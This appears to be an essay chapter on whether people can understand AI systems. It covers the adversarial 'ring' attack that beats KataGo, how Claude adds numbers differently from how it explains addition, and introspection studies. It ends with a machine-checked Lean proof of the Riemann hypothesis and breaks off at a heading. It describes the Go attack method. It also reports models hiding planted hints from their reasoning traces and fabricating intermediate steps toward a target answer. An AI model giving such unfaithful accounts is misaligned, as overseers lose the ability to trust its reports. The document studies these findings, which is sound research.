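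Researchers also disagree about how detailed the shared structure is. Koepke and colleagues found that models agree far less about which items are closest when the set of photographs is much larger. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this drop to a change in what the test measures. Among a thousand photographs, the ten closest to a beagle may be assorted dogs, while among a million they may all be beagles in the same pose. Two models can agree on the closest photographs in the smaller set but disagree in the larger one.

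*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that such agreement may be partly a spurious correlation and argues that researchers should examine how each system uses its representations. The comparison is also biased toward agreement because people took the photographs and wrote the captions.

Even complete convergence would not prove Explanatory Optimism because, as Pierucci and colleagues point out, two networks could share a concept that no human can understand. A lack of convergence also doesn't make a network harder to understand. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and compared the networks' replies to a well-known opening, the Ruy Lopez. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave a similar probability to a different reply. Grandmasters have studied both replies for many years and consider them about equally good.

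## Go programs that beat champions and lose to a simple trick

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's chess had to work out for themselves why its moves were good. Go players have been doing the same since March 2016, when AlphaGo, an earlier program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

### Move 37

On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a black stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Envisioning's *Move 37* reports that professional commentators at first took this for a mistake. Lee spent 15 minutes on his reply, according to Bailey's *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017). Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

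One of AlphaGo's networks had learned from human games to predict which move an expert would play. It put the chance of an expert playing move 37 at about one in ten thousand, which explains why the commentators were surprised. That estimate doesn't explain why AlphaGo chose the move, because it doesn't measure how good the move is. AlphaGo's search also took account of who was likely to win, and it rated the move above the alternatives.

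Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo five months earlier, wrote for Google Arts & Culture that the move "goes against all conventional teaching". Players had learned that pressing down on an opponent's stone from the fifth line gives away too much territory along the side. Those who studied the game afterwards argued that the move was worth the lost territory because it gave Black influence over the center and supported black stones elsewhere.

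This is a good reason to play the move, but it may not be why AlphaGo played it. One could test this by giving White a strong group in the center, so that influence there was worth little, and checking whether AlphaGo still chose the same point. If it did, the players' reason would not explain the choice. If it didn't, the choice would depend on the center in some way, though AlphaGo might still have nothing inside it corresponding to "influence". The players also knew that AlphaGo had won, and many of them could easily have explained why the move was bad if AlphaGo had lost.

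Using Dennett's intentional stance, we can say that AlphaGo chooses good moves, that this move was good because of its effect on the center, and that AlphaGo therefore chose it. This argument depends entirely on AlphaGo's record. It works only for the kinds of positions the program plays well, and we can't use it to predict where the program will fail.

### Living groups and dead ones

Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory. Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A single stone in the middle of an empty board has four liberties, and two stones side by side have six. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

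A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it. Players usually make a group safe by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes. To capture the group, the opponent would have to fill both eyes, but a stone placed in either one would have no liberties, and most rule sets forbid such a move. A group is dead if its owner cannot save it. When two groups without eyes enclose each other, the one with more liberties usually survives, so players have to count liberties accurately.

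In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues found a way to defeat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker starts a small group that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and fills the empty points next to it until it can capture the whole ring, which usually decides the game.

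KataGo has plenty of time to prevent this by connecting the ring to another of its groups or capturing some of the stones around it. In one game that a Go expert on the team analyzed, KataGo could have saved its ring until move 189, and the expert thought that someone who had played for only a few months might have found the right move. A beginner can trace the ring, count each liberty once and see that few are left.

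### An amateur beats the machine

Wang and colleagues discovered this trick by training a second program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. Their first attempt won by getting KataGo to pass too early. After they blocked that, the program found the ring.

The attacking program won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo stronger than any human. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and that estimate often dropped sharply only one move before it lost the ring of stones. The researchers also had KataGo search a billion positions from each of five positions in which it still had a winning move, and it chose a losing move every time.

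The attacking program plays Go poorly. It ranked near beginner level after more than 2,300 games on a public server, and *Human games* shows it losing to Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go.

People can also learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the program's games and then, without a computer's help, played the top KataGo-based player on the same server. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games, and won even after giving the machine nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

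### Two rules that agree in nearly every game

Before these games, KataGo seemed to know when a group was alive, but its record also fitted a rule that gives the right answer unless the group forms a large ring. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested such a rule in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*.

KataGo's network was convolutional, so at each layer every point on the board received information only from the points around it. Wu thinks the network may count liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. In a row of three stones with empty points all around, the total would be three at the left stone, five at the middle stone and eight at the right stone, which is correct. In a ring, the total can return to its starting stone and go around again, so the network might count five liberties as ten or fifteen. To avoid this, it would have to keep track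 of which liberties it had already counted, which is harder to learn.

Wu estimates that the simpler method would work in more than 99.9% of games. Large rings that are not already safe matter in a professional game only once every few years, and it usually makes the Go news when one does. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so almost nothing in its training favored the better method.

A ring of stones can separate the two rules, whereas Quine's linguist could never find a situation that separated rabbits from rabbit stages. But nobody had tried a ring, and more wins in ordinary games would have added almost no evidence, because both rules predict the same moves in them.

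Even the best players credit these programs with knowledge because of their results. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one, with a two-stone advantage in each game and without using the ring trick. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, adds that when a program leaves an unsettled group alone, human opponents almost always assume that it has an answer ready and avoid the fight. That assumption is usually sensible, but it is wrong when the group forms a ring.

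### What happens inside the network

Wu said he was more than 70% confident in his account, but he had not confirmed it by tracing the steps inside the network. The best evidence for it comes from editing positions, as when Wang and colleagues broke a ring by changing the color of one stone. The change altered the score by at most one point and did not affect which groups were alive, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

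They also compared the network's activations in positions with a ring and positions without one. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels, each of which holds one number for every point on the board, differed sharply. The same channels differed between the original network and one that had practiced against the attack. Moving a stone had no such effect when the ring was already broken. But differences between the two networks began to appear several layers earlier, so these channels may only reflect an error that arises in an earlier layer. The researchers did not report changing the channels to see whether KataGo then saved its ring, which would have been a stronger test.

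In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) cast doubt on part of Wu's explanation. They trained a Go program built on a transformer and found the same weakness, even though a transformer can combine information from distant points in a single layer and so does not need to pass totals from neighbor to neighbor. They suspect the cause is self-play training, in which a program meets only opponents that share its habits. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu later put more weight on the shortage of examples, saying that what the network learns from ordinary fights does not carry over well enough to rings.

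By Marr's method, these breakdowns show that the network has no way of counting liberties that works for every group, but not what it does instead.

### Attempts to repair the fault

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to start 0.08% of its practice games from positions with rings, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attack soon stopped working. Wang and colleagues then trained their program further against the improved KataGo. Their program used a slightly different ring and won 47% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

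Tseng and colleagues tested later versions and two other repairs: nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other, and the transformer. The table gives the results against attacks trained specifically for each program, with the defender always searching 65,536 positions per move. The first figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary.

| Repair | Games lost to a new ring attack |
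|---|---|
| Practice on chosen positions, December 2023 | 27% |
| Practice on chosen positions, May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 42% |
| Transformer instead of a convolutional network | 78% |

The attackers trained for different lengths of time, so the table can't be used to rank the repairs. Each repair made attacks require more computation, but none prevented them. Another attacker was trained with less than 5% of the computation spent on the nine-round defender. It won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions, but only 4% when the defender searched 4,096.

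A program that mixes the two kinds of network resisted old attacks better. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested one on 24 recorded games and reduced the attack's chance of success from 70% to 24%. But those attacks were not trained against the new program, and Tseng and colleagues had found that a fixed attack is easier to defend against than one trained against the defending program.

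They also came across a fault unrelated to rings. KataGo sometimes gives away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stops it from recapturing. The network's input includes information about this rule, but Wu found that its predictions in these positions stayed the same when he changed the rule, presumably because the rule rarely matters.

### Human blind spots

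One could reply that people make mistakes too. Wu points out that some races between groups are hard even for professionals who have studied them all their lives, and nobody concludes that these players don't know what a living group is. So a single blunder, or even a kind of blunder, is weak evidence that a player lacks a concept.

How the mistake responds to correction matters more. Tseng and colleagues say it is easy to teach a novice to defend against the ring, and that people find one version about as easy to handle as another. KataGo's weights do not change while it plays, so the fair comparison is with retraining. After retraining on many practice games, KataGo could handle the rings it had met, but it still lost to rings of a different size or with different stones inside. More thinking time helped only partly. In ten positions where KataGo had gone wrong, it found a winning move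 in eight after searching 500,000 positions, but searching a billion was not enough in the five harder positions mentioned earlier.

People who know what a living group is can apply the idea to shapes they have never seen. KataGo's failures suggest that it has a narrower concept that usually gives the same answers. Some participants in the online discussion said instead that it had almost learned the right concept. Choosing between these descriptions matters less than knowing which positions they cover. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases".

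### What professionals learned from the programs

Professionals have still learned a lot from these programs. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, comparing each move with the one the program would have played. After such programs appeared, the quality of human moves rose, and players more often chose moves that did not appear in earlier recorded games. These new moves also became more closely associated with good play.

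The study compares periods, so it cannot prove that the programs caused the change. A program also judged the players, so someone who memorized a program's top-rated moves would score well without knowing what they were for.

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, looked for changes beyond individual moves. They had KataGo predict who would end up with each point on the board, added a stone at random, and recorded which groups and contested areas changed together. Repeating this measured how far one move could affect the rest of the board. Professionals have scored higher since 2016 than in 2000–2015, and closer to the programs. Better play alone would not explain the rise, because the score falls as players' rank rises.

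But the rise began around 2008, long before AlphaGo, when Go programs were still much weaker than professionals. Players also didn't simply copy the programs' visible habits, such as how far from the last move to play. Like the programs, they seem to leave more of the board unsettled, but they make more errors as the fights accumulate, while the programs' error rates stay low.

Judged by what a person can do, this is real learning. It required no knowledge of how the networks work, but it also did not keep people from being wrong about them. Professionals and amateurs had trained with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had ever exploited the ring. Pelrine learned to exploit it by studying the games of a program that plays like a beginner. The trick would be of little use against a human professional, who would save the ring.

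## A language model that adds one way and describes another

A Go program outputs only moves, but you can ask a language model to explain how it reached an answer. In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported asking Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, how it had added 36 and 59. They had also traced how the model did the sum, so they could check its explanation.

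### Two paths to 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude adds 36 and 59 along several paths at once. One path estimates the size of the answer, arriving at a sum near 92 from inputs near 36 and near 60. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, which give a number ending in 5. Each path raises the scores of the answers that fit it, and 95 fits both.

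No step in this procedure carries a 1. Instead, the estimate of size determines the tens digit. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. If the estimate had been 89, the closest would have been 85, the same answer a clerk gets by forgetting to carry.

For the last digit, Claude relies on something like the addition table that children memorize. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, explain why it needs one. Suppose a unit adds a contribution from each of the two digits and becomes active when the total *T* is above a threshold. We want it to detect pairs that add up to 5, so it must respond to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But swapping the second digits doesn't change the combined total:

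*T*(1, 4) + *T*(2, 3) = *T*(1, 3) + *T*(2, 4).

If both totals on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too, so the unit will also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A network therefore cannot detect "adds up to 5" in one step. It first has to recognize particular pairs.

Claude also uses the entry for 6 and 9 outside arithmetic. One example is predicting the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998.

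Then they asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied, "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens". They traced the sum again in this conversation and found the same paths as before.

### How the researchers traced the paths

Many of Claude's units respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to serve as a more readable substitute. It reproduces the output of Claude's calculating layers using 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a time. The second network resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that it is trained to predict the layers' output from their input instead of reconstructing one set of activations.

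For each prompt, they added back the substitute's errors as unexplained "error nodes" and kept Claude's attention fixed. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, so a program can draw a graph of what influenced what. Removing the weakest nodes typically shrinks the graph to a tenth of its size and loses about 20% of the behavior it explains. People then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

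A graph of the substitute is only a hypothesis about Claude, so the researchers tested it on Claude itself. When they suppressed the features for a final 6, Claude confidently answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9, while its estimate of the sum's size hardly changed. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but Claude answered 91. These results are good evidence that the two paths are separate, but they also show that the labels don't describe exactly what the features do.

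Much of Claude's computation is missing from these graphs. The substitute's reconstruction error was 21.7%. For a smaller, 18-layer model, a substitute running without corrections chose the same next word or word fragment as the original in only half of the test cases. The method also shows what information attention moves from one place to another, but not why. When asked which of three options was the year the Second World War ended, Claude picked B, 1945. The graph traced this choice to a feature that marks B as the correct answer, but did not show how Claude identified B as correct.

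Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published examples that worked. Addition is one of the most reliable of these because they could check each feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Before this check, they had mislabeled several features. For example, they thought the entry for 6 and 9 was a feature that detects any sum ending in 5.

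### A helix or a bag of rules

Two other groups had studied arithmetic in smaller models whose weights are public, and they described it in quite different terms.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three models represent numbers on a kind of helix. Each number has a position along a line, which gives its size, and a position on each of four circles. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, so 36 and 46 share a place on the third. To add, the models seem to combine the helices for the two inputs into a helix for the sum, much as the small network did for modular addition.

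A helix takes only nine numbers to specify, one for the line and two for each of the four circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark gave a model the wrong first number, then replaced its activations for that number with a helix for the right one. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.21. Using the complete activations for the right number raised it by 8.34, and using a standard nine-number summary of them raised it by 6.13. On three of five other tasks, including division by 5, the helix did worse than the standard summary. Kantamneni and Tegmark also could not find the step that combines two helices into one.

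Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked at single units and found many small rules, as others had found in the Othello network. For 226 − 68, one unit responds because the result is between 150 and 180, while others respond to features such as an even first number. Each unit makes the answers that fit its rule slightly more likely, and together they favor 158. About 200 units per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce correct answers, and Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these to a type of rule that people would recognize.

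They then disabled all the units for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. With no units disabled, more rules applied on average to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. But the rules that applied to the problems it got wrong gave the correct answer slightly less support.

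These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. The helix is a representation, like the Othello network's board, and the rules are steps that use it. Ameisen and colleagues found features in Claude much like the rules, and they regard Claude's rough and exact paths as low- and high-precision versions of what the helix does. But some of their features, such as one for answers that begin with 95, can't be described naturally in terms of circles.

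Some models do keep track of carries. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites work that found attention components that pass on carries in models with about seven billion weights. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found that, in sums of several numbers, a model's activations for the same digit differ depending on the carry from the column to the right. In ten-digit sums, answers are often off by one, and *Close enough?* (2026) describes an account in which noise in a carry signal causes these errors. "I carried the 1" was not true of Claude adding 36 and 59, but it might be roughly true of another model or a longer sum.

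### Why the answer is not simply a lie

Lindsey and colleagues think Claude learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training adjusted its weights until the sums came out right, but it learned to explain by imitating explanations written by people, who carry digits when they add. Claude's reply therefore shows why 95 is the correct answer but describes the steps a person would take. Nothing in the study suggests that Claude knew its own steps and lied about them.

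People also misreport the causes of their choices. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. About 40% of shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. None mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied that it had mattered when the experimenters suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer the causes of their behavior from common ideas about what makes a good reason for a choice. An onlooker who shares those ideas will give much the same explanation.

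Claude also gave a plausible general theory in place of an observation. But a person who has just done a column sum on paper can usually report it correctly, because she could see each digit as she worked. Claude had settled on 95 before it wrote anything. If it had written out the column sum first, those digits would have been part of the input for its next words, and the same description could have been largely true.

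Even written reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. In experiments reviewed by *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models used hints about the answer that researchers had planted in the prompt, but mentioned them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. Lindsey and colleagues also found a case where Claude started from a target answer and made up an intermediate result that would lead to it. This is closer to deception than the reply about carrying, because the written steps hide where the answer came from.

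### Testing whether a model can observe itself

If an onlooker can explain a choice as well as the person who made it, that person's explanation needn't come from looking inward. Researchers have applied this test to language models by asking whether a model has privileged access, meaning it knows something about itself that others could not learn from the same evidence.

Tests of whether language models have special access to their own workings have given mixed results. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations, and it did better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behavior. But when Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, a model's answers matched the probabilities it gave those sentences no better than other models' answers did. Models can also tell from a sentence they have just written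 how much randomness the settings allowed in their choice of words, but *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) points out that another model can do this equally well by reading the same sentence.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed a model's internal state and checked whether its report of that state changed too. For example, he obtained a pattern for text in capitals by subtracting the model's activations for an ordinary prompt from those for a prompt in capitals. He then told the model that he might inject a "thought", added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it detected an injected thought related to loudness or shouting.

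Lindsey requires a report to meet four conditions before he counts it as introspective:

1. It has to be accurate.
2. It has to depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would produce a different report.
3. The model must not have inferred the state from its own earlier output.
4. The model must have registered the state as its own before describing it.

The fourth condition excludes a model that begins "I am thinking about" and then says "love" only because someone has stimulated the units for that word. Asking the model whether it notices an unusual thought helps test this condition, because the injected pattern does not directly prompt the answer "yes". Lindsey regards this as indirect evidence and does not claim to have shown that the condition holds.

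Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength, and did better than the older models in the study. They reported the concept before writing anything related to it, so they could not have inferred it from their own text. They may have invented other details in their replies, such as describing the thought as "overly intense".

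In another experiment, Lindsey made it look as if the model had answered with an irrelevant word, "bread". When asked about it, the model said the word was an accident. When he added the pattern for bread to its earlier activations, it accepted the word as intended. The model's answer about whether it had meant the word evidently depended on those activations, so he could also make it claim an intention it had never had.

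Later studies have examined what such reports depend on. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the prompt states that half the trials contain no injection, and a separate judge checks whether the model named the right word. A model that always answered yes would be right about the injection half the time, but it would rarely guess the word. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites Lederman and Mahowald's description of the ability as "content-agnostic", which suggests that models may detect a disturbance without being able to identify its content. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), researchers altered a model's hidden states but not the text it could see, and its reports changed accordingly.

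There is good evidence that models can sometimes report on an internal state, but all of these experiments test whether something is present, and a few also test what it is. To explain how it added 36 and 59, a model would have to report several steps and how they fit together. Nisbett and Wilson similarly distinguished the contents of people's minds, which they thought people could often report, from the processes that produced them. Lindsey's second condition suggests a test for Claude. If researchers suppress the features for a final 6 and Claude answers 98, an explanation that depends on its actual steps should change to fit, while one copied from textbooks would still describe 6 + 9 = 15.

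### Training models to explain themselves

Ordinary training rewards explanations that resemble what people write, so researchers have tried rewarding accurate ones instead. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices, such as between apartments, according to randomly chosen weights for features like light and quiet. The models could then report these weights fairly well without having been told them, and further training on such reports made later reports more accurate. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that anyone who can sample enough of a model's choices can estimate its weights too.

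Li and colleagues trained models to describe their own internal features and the causes of their outputs. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), a model needed much less training data to explain itself than to explain a different model. Karvonen and colleagues trained helper models, called Activation Oracles, to take activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language.

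*Can LLMs Introspect?* accepts that models explain their own activations better than other models can, but denies that this is evidence of introspection. A model already works with activations in its own format, while another model must first learn to translate them. This objection matters if the question is whether models introspect. Someone who only wants a correct explanation can accept the advantage of a shared format, as long as the explanation is also correct for activations unlike those in the training examples.

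Checking a model's report of how it made a decision is difficult because it requires knowing independently how the model made it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* suggests testing whether the model uses some of the same internal computation to make a decision and to report on it. This test doesn't require anyone to understand the report, so it can't show that the report is complete or that a reader would understand it.

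### New words for machine concepts

Even a model with perfect access to its own states would have to describe them in words that people invented for other purposes. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that researchers should coin new words. If they call a unit that responds to positive reviews a "sentiment" unit, they will tend to assume that it matches the human idea of sentiment. A new label reminds them that the unit probably differs from that idea in ways they have yet to discover. They can also combine a new word with other words, which they can't do with a list of activations.

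Hewitt and colleagues concede that long descriptions in existing words may be able to express almost anything, but they think this would be too cumbersome. Without the word "house", we would have to repeat a description every time we mentioned a house, and could hardly form "houseboat". Hewitt and colleagues also expect human and machine concepts to diverge once machines become superhuman, because people will then lack the concepts behind what the machines can do. Others expect the concepts to converge as models improve.

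Their method adds one word to a model's vocabulary. A language model represents each word it reads as a list of numbers. Training uses pairs of better and worse responses to prompts that contain the new word, and it adjusts only that word's list. Nothing else in the model changes, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

They tried this with Gemma, a language model from Google. When they asked for responses of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words, Gemma never produced the right length. When they replaced "ensure" in the request with a new word trained on responses of the right length, Gemma did so much more often. They trained another word to mean "different from your previous answers" and tested it on guessing a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within ten tries 69% of the time. Gemma guessed 5 and 7 far more often than other numbers, and would succeed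 only about 20% of the time even after a hundred tries. With the new word, its guesses varied far more and its chance of success rose sharply.

The researchers used both words to teach a machine a human concept. Only in the third experiment did they train a word for the machine's own concept. Gemma scored its own responses, and the researchers trained the word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this new sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one, but when asked for one that was extremely "not good", it refused, as if the recipe were dangerous. On average, Gemma scored the "good" responses 3.8 out of 5 and the "not good" ones 3.2.

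Gemma could use its new word in a phrase it had not trained on, but people learned little about what the word meant. They could see that Gemma disfavored refusals and perhaps favored rich language, but existing words already describe both patterns. Unless people can predict which new responses Gemma would call good, the word only lets them mention the machine, as Cappelen and Dever warned.

Later in 2025, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt and other colleagues asked models to define such words. One model said that a word trained on incorrect answers described answers that lack completeness, coherence or meaning. To check a definition, the researchers put it into a prompt in place of the new word and measured whether the model behaved the same way. Many definitions passed, which is better evidence for them than sounding right. But some of the synonyms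 that models offered had the right effect on models and seemed unrelated to human readers, so a definition can pass this test without helping a person understand the word.

### Explaining a system by its beliefs and goals

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that knowing which concepts are active in a system is not enough. The concepts *kill* and *humans* could both be active in a system whose instruction to itself is "Don't kill humans". We also need to know the system's attitude to a complete statement. For example, a system might represent the statement that banks often refuse loans to a certain group because it believes this, wants it to be true, or is only supposing it for the sake of argument.

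Chalmers therefore wants explanations in terms of beliefs, goals and credences (degrees of belief). His long-term aim is a "thought logger", a program that reads a system's internal states and records its attitudes as they change. For a chess program, an entry might list the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and the resulting goal of making that move. Further entries could give the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it.

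This is a version of the linguist's problem with more evidence. Davidson's interpreter can observe only behavior. The philosopher David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man named Karl and working out his beliefs, desires and meanings from those facts. Nobody can know all this about a person, but engineers have nearly all the corresponding facts about a neural network. To infer attitudes such as beliefs and desires from these facts, Chalmers draws on two principles from theories of mental content. Under the first, a state represents whatever it carries information about, which a probe can reveal. Under the second, it represents whatever it leads the system to act on, which researchers can find out by altering the state.

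Existing methods explain only part of how a model decides. Researchers have edited a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advises tourists to fly there. But the edited model did not name the Eiffel Tower when asked to complete a sentence about a tower in Rome, so the edit had not given it a stable belief. Feng and colleagues combined probes for names and countries with a probe that detects which name goes with which country, and could read out statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". But they had to choose the names, countries and relations in advance. Sparse autoencoders can find features nobody has asked about, but these are mostly concepts, not complete statements. A model's written reasoning consists of statements, but it may not match what happens inside the model.

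Chalmers argues that the project can work even if a language model has no beliefs or goals to log. This is his reply to the most obvious objection, that a model has none, perhaps because it lacks consciousness, understanding or a mind. Even a thermostat represents the current temperature and has a target, and we can use those states to explain what it does without deciding whether it has a mind. He calls such states "generalized propositional attitudes".

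That reply avoids a dispute about minds, but it sets a very low standard. If a thermostat meets it, showing that a model has such attitudes tells us little, and the explanation is only as good as the predictions it supports. Chalmers expects any system with beliefs and goals to do roughly what it believes will achieve its goals. A model whose answer changes with the wording of the question may have no stable belief to which this principle could apply, though Chalmers notes that the same is sometimes true of people.

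He also considers the objection that an account of the algorithm could predict everything without mentioning attitudes. He answers, as Dennett does about the Martians, that such an account may miss useful patterns. For Claude's sum, a log might contain the entries "the total is near 92", "it ends in 5" and "it is 95". This log would be short, readable and much closer to the truth than Claude's own explanation, and researchers could test each entry by altering the features behind it.

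A model's goals would be harder to record than these judgments. Researchers could use the actual board to label Othello positions, but they have no comparable way to label a model's goals, because those are what they are trying to find out.

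## A proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was checked before anyone understood it

Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 was easy to read but did not match the steps it had used. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and a later version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians considered the most important open problem in their subject. Unlike that account, their proof could be checked at every step by a computer, but nobody had read it from beginning to end.

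### A question about prime numbers

For any number *s* greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …

When *s* is 2, the total is about 1.645. Leonhard Euler found that multiplying together one factor for each prime number gives the same value, because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) explains that this is why the function carries information about the primes.

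The sum has no finite total when *s* is 1 or less, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to every complex number except 1. A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have a real part of ½, which would put them on a single line.

The positions of the zeros determine how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. A standard formula predicts 78,628 primes below a million, and there are 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error for primes below a million cannot exceed about 550. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that thousands of published results had assumed the hypothesis.

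### Seventeen million lines and no paper

On 20 November Alpöge released 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have written in total. The files also prove the matching statement for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13.

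Alpöge published a four-page note but no paper, and Maier reports that he admitted he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He said that a written version was more than 250,000 pages long. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later said this figure was a joke and the length was about 60,000 pages. He had let the proof grow because he could not produce anything readable anyway, and he expected most of it to be unnecessary.

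### What the checkers established

Each step of a Lean proof applies one of a fixed set of logical rules. A small program called the kernel checks every step. If it accepts them all, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms, no matter who wrote the proof or how they found it.

Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had proposed four questions about any such code in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the formal statement and not a subtly different one? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? The last question was serious because Lean had recently had such a bug.

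The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four the day after the release. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that its theorem was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as defined in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided set theory is sound.

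No program can confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, so a person has to read it. Xena shows how easily such a statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a version that says only "natural numbers" is false: 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, so the mistake would come to light. A mistake that made the statement too easy would be more dangerous. If the formal statement had accidentally excluded every zero off the line, it would be trivially true and the kernel would accept a proof of it.

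There is very little to read. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the files, shows that two of them contain the whole claim. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the statements clause by clause. Mathlib's version states that if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction happens to give about −0.977 there. If it had given 0, the statement would have been false without the exception for 1.

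So a person who reads about twenty lines can be nearly certain that the hypothesis is true. Like the endgame table's complete tree of moves and replies, the other 17 million lines justify the result without helping a reader see why it holds.

### The parts of the argument

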